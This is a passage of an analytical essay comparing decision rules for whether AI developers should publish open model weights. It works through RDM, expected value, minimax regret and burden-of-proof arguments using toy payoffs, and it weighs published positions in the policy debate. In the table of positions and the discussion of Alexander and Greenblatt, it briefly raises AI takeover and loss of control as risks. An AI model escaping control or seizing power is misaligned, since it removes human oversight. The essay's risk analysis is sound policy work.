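Robalino and Lempert (2000) used an early version of the method to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They searched for the most varied set of futures that matched the record of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and found 1,611. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. The combination was the robust choice, both by the range of futures in which it did well and by minimax regret.

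RAND now uses RDM for water planning, energy and coastal protection. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems like climate change. Model releases are similar, but they have too little history for the kind of check Robalino and Lempert used to narrow down the futures they considered.

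### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares expected utility, the precautionary principle and three kinds of robustness on a problem that resembles publishing weights. A town on a clear lake wants to grow, but growth pollutes the lake with phosphorus. Above some unknown concentration, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps permanently.

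ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds the model, sets out the equations. While the lake is clear,

next year's concentration = 0.2 × this year's concentration + natural inflow + the town's pollution

The natural inflow averages 0.1. Once the concentration passes the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 units of phosphorus every year. If the town then stopped polluting, the concentration would settle at about (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8, or 0.44. The lake would clear again if the threshold were 0.9, but it would almost certainly stay cloudy if the threshold were 0.3.

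The town gains one point for each unit of pollution and loses ten for each cloudy year. Its scientists put the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely near 0.8. If the town fully trusts this estimate, a bold strategy has the highest expected utility. It starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year and gradually increases the amount. A cautious strategy starts with 0.01 units and keeps a safety margin about twice as large. Under both strategies, the town adjusts its pollution as it learns more about the threshold, but its measurements are less precise when the lake is far from the threshold.

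The course's simulation gave these average results over a century, with later years discounted by 3% a year:

| True threshold | Bold strategy | Cautious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

A whole century of cloudy water would cost about 325 points, so with the low threshold the bold strategy ruins the lake almost at once. The town cuts its pollution only after the damage is done. If 0.3 and 0.9 were the only possible thresholds, the bold strategy would have the higher expected value only if the chance of the lower one were below about 2.6%. (These figures are rough. The course could not fully reproduce the original results, and its instructor estimated the cautious strategy from a graph.)

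Lempert and Collins defined robustness in three ways: accepting less than the best possible performance in order to depend less on assumptions, doing well enough over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They argue that these approaches keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings. They conclude that robust strategies may be better than the strategy that maximizes expected utility when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

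*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, a later study of a similar lake, also found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse when re-tested under deep uncertainty. But defenders of expected value can fairly blame the town's beliefs rather than the rule. Under the scientists' estimate, a threshold near 0.3 is almost impossible, and a town that gave it a 5% chance would have chosen caution by expected value too. The town's lake is also only one simple model, and different definitions of robustness can rank options differently in other problems.

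The condition of having enough options matters a great deal for AI models. The town can choose any level of pollution, but a developer that considers only publishing or withholding the weights has no intermediate choice.

### Four release policies

Commey applies some of the same ideas to open weights. The model compares four policies:

- controlled access, through a hosted service or for approved users only
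- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights later
- immediate publication with default safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

Sophisticated attackers and defenders can both look for substitutes while the developer withholds the weights. At the baseline values, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take 1.43 years, so withholding delays defenders for longer. After one year, publication would still add about 50% of the model's capability for defenders and 39% for attackers. Publication also gives access to a separate group, opportunists. Default safeguards, which sophisticated attackers remove, deter 62% of opportunists' misuse but make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

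Harm depends on the gap between attackers and defenders:

gap = starting gap + attackers' gain from a model − defenders' gain from a model

Defenders gain more when a policy reaches more of them, and harm rises faster as the gap widens. The welfare of a policy is the discounted sum of its benefits minus its harms, with a further one-off loss for weights that nobody can recall. Putting the baseline values into Commey's equations gives this breakdown:

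| | Controlled access | Open, with safeguards | Open, minimally restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from the gap | −1.62 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
| Irreversible loss | 0 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Welfare | −1.459 | −1.112 | −1.955 |

The defender-first window does slightly better than any of these, at −1.067, with public release after 1.72 years. Commey allowed a maximum of two years and warns against treating the 1.72 as a recommendation. (The totals are negative because attackers do some harm under every policy, so only the differences matter.)

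With the illustrative baseline figures, safeguarded publication beats controlled access by about 0.35, with its larger benefits contributing 0.74 in its favor. If all four policies brought the same benefits, controlled access would rank first. The ranking depends heavily on how much people gain from having the weights themselves, through benefits such as privacy, competition and local control.

A defender-first window creates a head start only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

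μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At the baseline, defenders take about five months on average and the window has a 72% chance of working. An eleven-day window would lower that to about 7%. Even a one-year window would work only 11% of the time if defenders took two years on average and attackers three months.

The treatment of irreversible harm is harder to accept. The model discounts the future at 35% a year, so harm ten years away counts for about 3% as much as harm today. It therefore has to represent permanent damage mainly through the one-off loss of 0.38. With the other inputs at their baseline values, that loss would have to reach about 0.73 before controlled access overtook safeguarded publication, and about 1.16 before it overtook the defender-first window. Commey tests values only up to 0.90, but someone who thinks a published model could contribute to a pandemic might well choose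 a higher one.

### What 2,048 combinations can show

To see how far the ranking depends on the baseline, Commey varied thirteen inputs together, including how quickly each side finds substitutes, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the effect of safeguards, the size of the benefits and the irreversible loss. Among 2,048 combinations spread evenly through the chosen ranges, safeguarded publication had the highest welfare in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%.

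The amount of opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on how often controlled access ranked first, which rose from 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2% in the highest. That share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness grew. The speed at which attackers find substitutes, which is central to Commey's argument, had a smaller effect, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. For a developer using this model, research on how many opportunists a release would enable may therefore be more useful than research on how quickly skilled attackers would find substitutes.

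These percentages show how many of the tested combinations each policy won, not how likely it is to be best. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing mechanisms, and nobody knows how likely the values inside them are. Controlled access won only 7.7% of the combinations with narrower ranges but 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%. The wide ranges include cases with nearly three times the baseline misuse and cases in which openness brings no extra benefits, so more of the combinations favour control.

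Even with fixed ranges, the percentages depend on how the analyst spaces the tests. If the analyst tests the running example at evenly spaced values of p between 0.1% and 10%, Release has the highest expected value in about a third of the tests, and Stage in the rest. If the analyst spaces the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, Release has the highest expected value in about three-quarters of the tests.

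Counting wins also ignores their size. The defender-first window won 642 combinations, but in 118 of them its lead was less than 0.01. A policy could narrowly win most combinations and be disastrous in the others.

Commey maps expected welfare under different assumptions, which is only part of an RDM study. The map shows which policy ranks first under each combination of assumptions, but not whether that policy is good enough, because Commey sets no standard for an acceptable result. The policies also stay the same throughout, except for the length of the window. An RDM analyst would take the combinations in which a promising policy does badly and redesign it to do better in them.

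### Pass marks for the release example

An analyst could do this for the running example by setting pass marks. Suppose the developer and its critics agree that an option must be worth at least +50 if the model is harmless and no worse than −100 if it is dangerous. Release fails because it is worth −900 if the model is dangerous, and Withhold fails because it is worth 0 if the model is harmless. Only Stage passes, at +70 and −45.

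But Stage's payoff of −45 in the Dangerous state depends on the harm being 900 and the tests finding 95% of dangers. The next table gives this payoff under other assumptions.

| Harm if a dangerous model gets out | Tests find 80% | Tests find 90% | Tests find 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −60 | −30 | −15 |
| 900 | −180 | −90 | −45 |
| 2,700 | −540 | −270 | −135 |

Stage passes in five of the nine cases. It fails when the harm multiplied by the share of dangers the tests miss exceeds 100. It would also fail in a harmless world if delay subtracted more than 50 points instead of 30.

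The developer can now try to improve the option, for example by removing virology data from the model's training, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested. Suppose retraining the model this way reduces the benefit by 5 points and halves the harm. The filtered version of Stage is then worth +65 and −22.5 under the original assumptions and passes in seven of the nine cases. It fails only when the harm is 2,700 and the tests find at most 90% of dangers. Immediate release with filtering still fails in all nine.

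At p = 1%, with the original assumptions, the filtered version has an expected value of about 64 points, compared with 69 for ordinary staging. The developer gives up nearly 5 points on average to reduce the damage if it is wrong about its tests.

Withhold can be improved too. Commey suggested, with cases like the Hugging Face break-in in mind, that critical organisations keep a vetted model on their own machines. The developer would not have to publish this model. If supplying copies to hospitals and security teams preserved half the benefit of open weights, this option would be worth +50 and 0 and would just pass both marks. It would fail if a recipient leaked the weights, so the analyst would have to test different chances of a leak.

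An RDM plan should also list warning signs and the developer's planned response to each. For example, the developer could extend testing if evaluators miss more than one in ten of the dangers that researchers plant in test models, or postpone release if people try to use the hosted version for weapons work. Commey recommends reopening a release decision when new foreign weights appear, when running a model becomes much cheaper, when users remove safeguards, or when promised defences don't arrive. These signs can favour different decisions. A comparable foreign model may reduce the harm that waiting prevents, while a fall in running costs may let more opportunists use the weights.

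### Monitoring after publication

NTIA took a similar approach to government policy in its 2024 report. It reached no overall verdict on open weights and advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to monitor the risks, collect and evaluate evidence, and be ready to act. Its discussion of deep uncertainty mentions plans that set out possible actions and times for reviewing them. A submission from Johns Hopkins University applied this idea to export controls on open models. It called for no immediate controls, but argued that the dangers of biologically capable models were serious enough for the government to prepare them in advance.

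This is sensible advice for a series of models, because the government can learn from one release before the next. It works best if danger grows gradually and weaker models give some warning. Hosted models can provide that warning, but the lag before open models catch up is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag for cyber tasks at six to ten months in 2025 and now estimates it at four to seven. A government that starts writing a law only after a hosted model shows a dangerous skill will probably be too late.

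Monitoring is much less useful once a model is public, because the government and others can then change only the conditions around it. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, stockpile treatments and repair vulnerable software. Pressure on companies that rent out hardware may help with a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot recommends running on at least 64 specialised chips. However, smaller models derived from it could need far fewer.

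Some of these defences are already being built. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects software vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to people who can fix them. According to Commey, Gold Eagle has begun to take in reports but has not published how quickly the faults are repaired or how much harm this prevents.

A developer that publishes immediately and promises to monitor the results still faces a loss of 900 in the Dangerous state, unless monitoring leads to action that reduces the harm. That action would have to prevent about 89% of the loss to meet the pass mark of −100. This may be possible for a software flaw that companies can patch within days, but it is much less plausible for an epidemic that is already spreading. A plan to publish and adapt can therefore work only as well as the defences that are ready when the warning comes,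 and those who propose such a plan should be able to say who will pay for these defences.

### Who chooses the pass marks

Whoever sets the pass marks can often decide the result. If a supporter of open weights required at least +80 in a harmless world and accepted losses of up to 1,000 in a dangerous one, only Release would pass. If an opponent set the marks at 0 and −40, only Withhold would pass. Ziosi and colleagues note that the criteria chosen when planning risk management determine how much risk counts as acceptable. The choice of input ranges can also affect the result, as the changing share for controlled access shows. Describing an option as "robust across 2,000 futures" can therefore make the analysis sound more objective than it is.

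Defenders of RDM can answer that every rule contains value judgements. The payoffs in an expected-value calculation, for example, reflect a view about how many years of delayed research are as bad as an epidemic. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) points out that methods like RDM pay more attention than standard decision theory to how people frame a decision, and thinks decision theorists could learn from this. If analysts publish their marks and ranges, critics can also substitute their own.

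This defence is persuasive only if the critics can do so. Anyone can understand an argument about whether p is 1% or 5%, but very few people can check the ranges of thirteen inputs in a computer model. Analysts can help by reporting which conclusions hold for many different marks, so that people can agree on a conclusion without agreeing on exact marks. In the original example, Stage is the only option that can pass for anyone who wants some benefit in a harmless world and won't accept a loss as large as 900 in a dangerous one. It passes if they ask for no more than +70 and accept a loss of 45.

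*Tough Enough?* (2022), by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, examines "robust satisficing", the norm of choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. One question it raises is whether the norm seems attractive only because people are implicitly using probabilities. Passing in seven of nine cases rather than five is a reason to prefer the filtered version of Stage only if the two extra cases are likely enough to matter. If everyone were certain that the harm was 900 and the tests found 95% of dangers, the extra robustness would be worth nothing.

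They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough". Suppose a six-month test found as many dangers as a year-long one and halved the loss from delay. Stage would then be worth +85 in a harmless world and −45 in a dangerous one. Both versions meet the pass marks, but the shorter test is better in a harmless world and no worse in a dangerous one, so it would be odd to treat them as equally good. An analyst can avoid this by using the pass marks only to remove unacceptable options and then choosing the best of the rest.

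That choice may reopen the argument about p. Under the original assumptions, ordinary staging and the filtered version both pass, and the filtered version has the higher expected value only if p is above about 18%. If the tests find only 80% of dangers, ordinary staging fails, and the filtered version has the higher expected value if p is above about 5%.

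## Whether the rule or the evidence decides the dispute over open weights

Different decision rules can lead people who agree on every number in the running example to recommend different options. But differences in rules don't explain the whole dispute over open weights. Few people in it name a rule, and they also disagree about the evidence, which dangers to count, and what to do when nobody can prove anything. One way to separate these disagreements is to apply someone else's rule to an author's evidence, then keep the rule and change the evidence.

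### Published positions

In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentator argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. In the commentator's view, risk depends on probability, harm and confidence in the estimates, so an uncertain estimate of severe harm should count for less. The commentator cites the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which found it unclear how much AI would help cyberattackers or people trying to make pandemic viruses, and warns that restriction would lead to "digital feudalism", with businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a few companies.

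The commentator accepts some limits. Governments could restrict tools with no plausible lawful use and, "if necessary," could require outside evaluators to test frontier models before release.

The technology industry made a similar case in July 2026 in an open letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want protections against demonstrated harms.

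Anthropic had not signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. However, he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

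*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. It proposes that states keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking AI chips, protecting the weights of the most advanced models, and encouraging companies to detect and block malicious use. A developer that published its weights could no longer protect them or block misuse. The strategy therefore implies that nobody should publish the weights of a model able to help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. For weaker models, its emphasis on economic competitiveness leaves room to weigh benefits against risks.

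In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that access to a model should depend on demonstrated safety. Most systems could stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, though others might use it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't expose the weights. In their view, developers should not release a model at all if they can't do so safely, even if most of the world never gets access. They recognise that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but they don't take this as evidence of safety because capabilities are advancing quickly.

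In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects criminals to use open models for hacking, yet he opposes fighting for a ban now. He thinks that governments will act after the first small disaster and that campaigning before then would use up political goodwill. He would save early action for dangers that give no such warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

The table summarises these positions. No author names a formal decision rule, so every entry in the rules column is an inference.

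| Position | Evidence accepted | States counted | Default if nothing is proved | Rule implied (inferred) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Little added risk so far; forecasts unreliable | Misuse; dependence on a few firms | Publish | Costs against benefits, with uncertain harms discounted | Open by default |
| Industry letter | Real risks, but defenders gain | Misuse; failures of closed models; concentrated power | Publish | Costs against benefits, counting demonstrated harms | No ban |
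| Anthropic (Amodei) | Attackers may gain more, at least in biology | Misuse; misaligned models; authoritarian power | Test first | Costs against benefits, after testing | Mandatory tests, no ban |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Capable AI lowers barriers to mass-casualty attacks | Terrorism; rival states; loss of control | Not stated | A limit on catastrophe, then costs against benefits | No open weights for models that enable such attacks (inferred) |
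| Özcan and colleagues | Capabilities are rising and users can remove safeguards | Misuse; accidental loss of safeguards; lost benefits | Restrict access | Judge by the upper end of the risk range | Tiered access |
| *Open Questions On Open Weights* | Misuse likely, but small disasters come first | Misuse; AI takeover; corporate control | Publish | Wait, unless a warning would come too late | No ban yet |

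### Keeping the evidence and changing the rule

None of these authors gives a probability for a single release, so the running example can only illustrate their arguments. In that example, Stage has a higher expected value than Release once p passes 3.4%. Suppose both sides agree that a developer should test first above that threshold. AI Frontiers' default would then be to publish unless the evidence shows that p is above 3.4%, while Özcan and colleagues' default would be to wait until the evidence shows that p is below it.

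If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, nobody can show either of these things, so AI Frontiers' default gives Release and Özcan and colleagues' default gives Stage. If Özcan and colleagues kept their evidence but adopted AI Frontiers' default, their verdict would change. Amodei's verdict would also change under that default, because a developer would no longer have to wait for the tests he wants.

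Whether AI Frontiers' verdict would change depends on which of the commentator's claims one accepts. The commentator writes that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and also that estimates of the danger are too uncertain to justify restrictions. If the advantages are negligible, p might lie between 0.1% and 1%, and even a developer that waits for proof of safety could publish. If nobody knows how large the advantages are, the range of p stays wide and the same developer should choose Stage. The two claims need different evidence, and the first was already open to dispute when the commentary appeared, since Anthropic had by then given its warning about Claude Opus 4.

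Low confidence also has opposite effects under different rules. Suppose the estimate of p is 10%, and the commentator multiplies the expected harm by a confidence level. Release then beats Stage whenever confidence is below about 32%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which judges options by their worst expected value, low confidence widens the range of p and makes the rule more likely to favor Stage. Someone who discounts a harm because it is uncertain assumes that the estimate is probably too high. This may be reasonable if they have good grounds to think that new general-purpose technologies are usually safe, but they would have to defend those grounds.

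For Hendrycks and colleagues, the result depends on the difference between what a model can do and what people do with it. A model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon and still leave p at 1%, because so few people would try. With the original payoffs, maximizing expected value leads to Release, while a ban on weapons-capable models requires Withhold. A supporter of the ban could say that a loss of 900 is much too small for a pandemic, but even with a loss of 9,000, maximizing expected value would lead to Stage, which is less strict than the ban.

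### Keeping the rule and changing the evidence

If researchers narrowed the range for p to between 5% and 10%, the whole range would be above 3.4%, so AI Frontiers' default would also give Stage. If they narrowed it to between 0.1% and 1%, the default of Özcan and colleagues would give Release. Amodei says he wants test results to settle whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it.

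The AI Frontiers commentator would still ask whether a cheaper measure could deal with the danger. If screening orders for synthetic DNA prevented 80% of the harm at little cost, the loss from a dangerous release would fall from 900 to 180. The threshold would rise to 14.9%, so Release would again be best even if p were 10%. But anyone who relies on this argument has to show that the screening exists and works.

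The signatories want protections against demonstrated harms, but they reject prohibition and don't describe any evidence that would justify keeping a particular model private, so it is harder to say what would change their minds. If no evidence could, their rule decides the matter whatever the evidence.

Alexander's verdict depends on a prediction about timing. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first. He admits that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no attempt between those two points. In that case, his own rule favours acting early. A ban after the first attack also couldn't recall the model the attacker used, though it could stop the release of more dangerous ones.

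Evidence about benefits can matter just as much. In Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, possible help against an AI takeover outweighed the expected deaths from misuse. In Commey's model, the top-ranked policy changed with the inputs even though the rule stayed the same.

| Position | Same evidence, different rule | Same rule, different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Changes to Stage if the range is wide, but not if the added risk is negligible | Changes to Stage if p is clearly high and nothing cheaper helps |
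| Industry letter | Changes to Stage if developers must first show safety | Unclear |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Changes to Release if critics must first show danger | Depends on the test results |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Can change to Release under expected value | Changes if the model can't help make such weapons |
| Özcan and colleagues | Changes to Release if critics must first show danger | Changes to Release if tests show safety |
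| *Open Questions On Open Weights* | Changes to Stage if developers must first show safety | Changes to early action if no small disaster would come first |

The rule has so much influence on the dispute now because the evidence is inconclusive. Most of these authors would have to change their verdicts if the evidence became clear, so the claim that the dispute depends more on the rule than on the evidence is only partly right.

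### When the rule matters

The next table applies several rules to three possible ranges for p, using the original payoffs.

| Range for p | Publish unless shown harmful | Wait until shown safe | Expected value | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | Release | Release | Release | Stage | Withhold |
| 0.1% to 10% | Release | Stage | Release or Stage, depending on the weights | Stage | Withhold |
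| 5% to 10% | Stage | Stage | Stage | Stage | Withhold |

Expected value and the rules that use a range can lead to different choices only when the range includes values on both sides of the 3.4% threshold. More research is therefore most useful when it can move an end of the range across that threshold. Narrowing the range from 0.1–10% to 0.5–8% would be a scientific achievement, but it wouldn't settle the dispute because the range would still include values on both sides.

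Maximin and minimax regret give the same answer in every row because they don't use p. Evidence can still change their verdicts if it removes a state or revises a payoff. If researchers could rule out the Dangerous state completely, both rules would pick Release. If attackers already had such good substitutes that the loss from a dangerous release fell below 30 points, minimax regret would pick Release, but maximin would still pick Withhold until the loss disappeared. A person who really used maximin would therefore have little reason to ask for better estimates of p. Amodei and the AI Frontiers commentator both want better tests, which suggests that neither is using it. (Matthew Tokson, in his Lawfare argument, is unusual in recommending maximin openly.)

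### States and baselines

Some apparent disagreements about decision rules are about which states of the world to count. The programmer antirez, who replied to Amodei, agrees that AI may soon be very dangerous. But he expects the first serious accident inside a leading company while it tests a new model, and he considers open weights the mildest of the risks. He could use the same rule as Amodei and still reach a different conclusion.

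An accident inside a company favours Release only if open models would help people prevent it or respond to it, as they helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in. If the accident would do the same harm whether or not another developer published its weights, it lowers the payoff of every option equally and doesn't change which one expected value or regret picks. The same reasoning applies to Amodei's main fear, that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US and use them for conquest or repression. He writes that it is irrelevant whether those models have open weights, so this fear has little bearing on the choice between Release and Stage.

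Dependence on a few companies affects the choice because it is a harm of keeping weights private. If it raises the loss from a year's delay from 30 points to 60, the threshold rises from 3.4% to about 6.6%. At p = 5%, the expected value of Stage then falls from 64 to 36, while that of Release stays at 50, so Release becomes the better choice. Two people who both use expected value could therefore disagree about publication only because they assign different losses to delay.

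The choice of baseline can have a similar effect. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 with the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Suppose R1 already gave attackers 90% of the help they could get from a new model. Compared with a world that has R1, the harm from publishing the new model falls from 900 to 90, and the threshold rises to 26% if the benefits stay the same. Someone who compares the new model with a world that has no such open model would still put the harm at 900. However, general benchmarks are weak evidence of how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have provided much less help than its scores suggest.

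### The burden of proof

If nobody can provide the required proof, a burden of proof settles the choice and so acts as a decision rule. It is an incomplete rule, because it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how strong the proof must be. In the running example, publishing unless someone shows harm gives the same result as judging every option by the most favourable probability in the range. Waiting until someone shows safety gives the same result as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. People may accept a burden of proof as ordinary fairness without noticing how optimistic or cautious it makes them.

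The burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high. Suppose an analyst spreads probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over values of p from 0.1% to 10%. The chance that p is below the 3.4% threshold is then about three in four. If a claim only has to be more likely than not, the developer can meet the standard and may publish no matter which side has the burden. If it has to be 95% certain, neither side can meet the standard, so whichever side has the burden loses.

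This is also why pre-release tests wouldn't end the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Frontiers commentator, even though both could accept them. A test that finds a clear danger is evidence for restriction. But if the results are ambiguous, the AI Frontiers commentator would publish by default, while Özcan and colleagues would keep access restricted. Amodei doesn't specify what should happen in that case. Ambiguous results may be common, given David Krueger's warning about the limits of current tests.

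A default can also affect whether anyone gathers the proof. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme to test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that White House officials told companies on 4 August that the programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that it covers only the most powerful closed models, at least for now. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on US press reports, says exempt models might face review later if they make a breakthrough in capability.

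The exemption fits badly with a rule that restricts open models only when the evidence is strong, because it removes one way to get that evidence before release. The government can test an open model after publication without the developer's permission, but the developer can't recall the weights if the results are bad. The exemption, however, may not reflect any rule about risk. Technology companies had objected to restrictions, and officials wanted to support American open models.

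The government has since considered other measures. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* cites a November Reuters report that officials were discussing whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. They had not restricted the models. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying Congress on the issue in December. The default had also prevailed in 2024, when NTIA reached no overall verdict on open weights.

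### Choosing a rule to suit a conclusion

If the evidence allows several answers, people can choose the rule that gives the answer they already want. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's business can help predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though both sell mostly closed models. A signature may not reveal everything a company wants. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei denies seeking a ban on open weights, but he could still support a restriction short of a ban.

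A company's interests don't make its argument wrong, but readers can still check whether it applies its rule consistently. For example, the AI Frontiers commentator wants confident evidence before governments act on the harms of openness. But digital feudalism is also a forecast, and the commentator concedes that the benefits of open models aren't guaranteed. If an analyst discounts the expected harm of misuse and the harm of delay by the same proportion, the 3.4% threshold stays the same. Discounting favours publication only if the evidence about misuse is weaker than the evidence about delay.

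Direct studies of open-weight AI are scarce, so Özcan and colleagues accept indirect evidence of its benefits from research into open science and open-source software. But they want developers to show that publication is safe, and they don't ask anyone to show that restricting access is safe. They could defend this difference by pointing out that publication is permanent, though that defence holds only to the extent that the losses from restriction are temporary.

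### Fixing the rule before testing

Committing to a rule before testing the model could make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient one. Tse and colleagues propose three zones. The developer publishes the weights in the green zone, stages the release or limits access (for example, to vetted researchers) in the yellow zone, and suspends the release in the red zone. They recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor them all. They also compare the danger with society's ability to cope, so the same model might be acceptable in a country with good DNA screening and unacceptable in one without it.

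In the running example, a commitment could prevent the developer from picking whichever decision rule gives the result it wants. Suppose testing leaves it with a range of 0.5% to 5%. If it wants to publish, it can weight the two ends equally, get an average of 2.75% and choose Release. If it wants to keep the model private, it can use the upper end, 5%, and choose Stage. It could not choose between these rules if it had announced beforehand that it would publish only if the upper end was below 3.4%.

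Tse and colleagues don't go that far with their zones. They want developers to set thresholds through an overall judgement, and they accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model because they tolerate different amounts of risk. This is realistic, but a developer that has already seen its results can still argue about where the boundary lies. Even with an exact threshold, the developer may choose a convenient range or payoff instead. It would have to fix its methods for setting both in advance too, and preferably let someone else estimate the range.

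Outsiders also have to be able to check whether the developer kept its commitment. They couldn't check this for gpt-oss, because OpenAI kept its thresholds private. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published the weights of Llama 4, its most advanced series of models at the time, without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Tests may reveal a danger nobody had considered, and it would be foolish to follow a rule that ignores it. A developer could change the rule in that case and publish what the old and new rules each recommend and why it made the change. Readers could then judge whether the new evidence justified the change or whether the developer simply disliked the old rule's recommendation.

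### Whether another rule can choose the rule

Committing to a rule early doesn't show which rule to commit to. One idea is to choose the option that the most rules select. At p = 1%, expected value selects Release, minimax regret selects Stage and maximin selects Withhold, so the three options tie. If the analyst adds Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a range of 0.1% to 10%, Stage wins with two rules, against one each for Release and Withhold. If the analyst also adds the rule that judges options by the most favourable probability, Release and Stage tie. The verdict therefore depends on which rules are included, much as minimax regret depends on which options are included.

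Weighting each rule by the probability that it is correct doesn't help much. Someone who chose maximin because they distrust probabilities has no reason to accept probabilities about rules. Weighting also requires a common scale for how bad an option is under each rule, but maximin only ranks outcomes.

Past results are also a poor guide to which rule is better, because a less careful rule can look better through luck. Suppose a developer has 20 models, each with an independent 5% chance of being dangerous. At that risk, Stage has a higher expected value than Release. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is dangerous, in which case publishing them all immediately would score 2,000 points and staging them all would score 1,400.

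Formal criteria don't settle the question either. Expected value satisfies independence but needs a probability. Maximin doesn't need one, but it compares options only by their worst outcomes, however unlikely those are. Someone has to judge which fault is worse, and any rule for making that judgement would also need a defence. A government could ask a representative body to choose the rule, such as the citizens' assembly that Greenblatt mentions. This would give the people who bear the risk a say, but it wouldn't prove that they had chosen the best rule.
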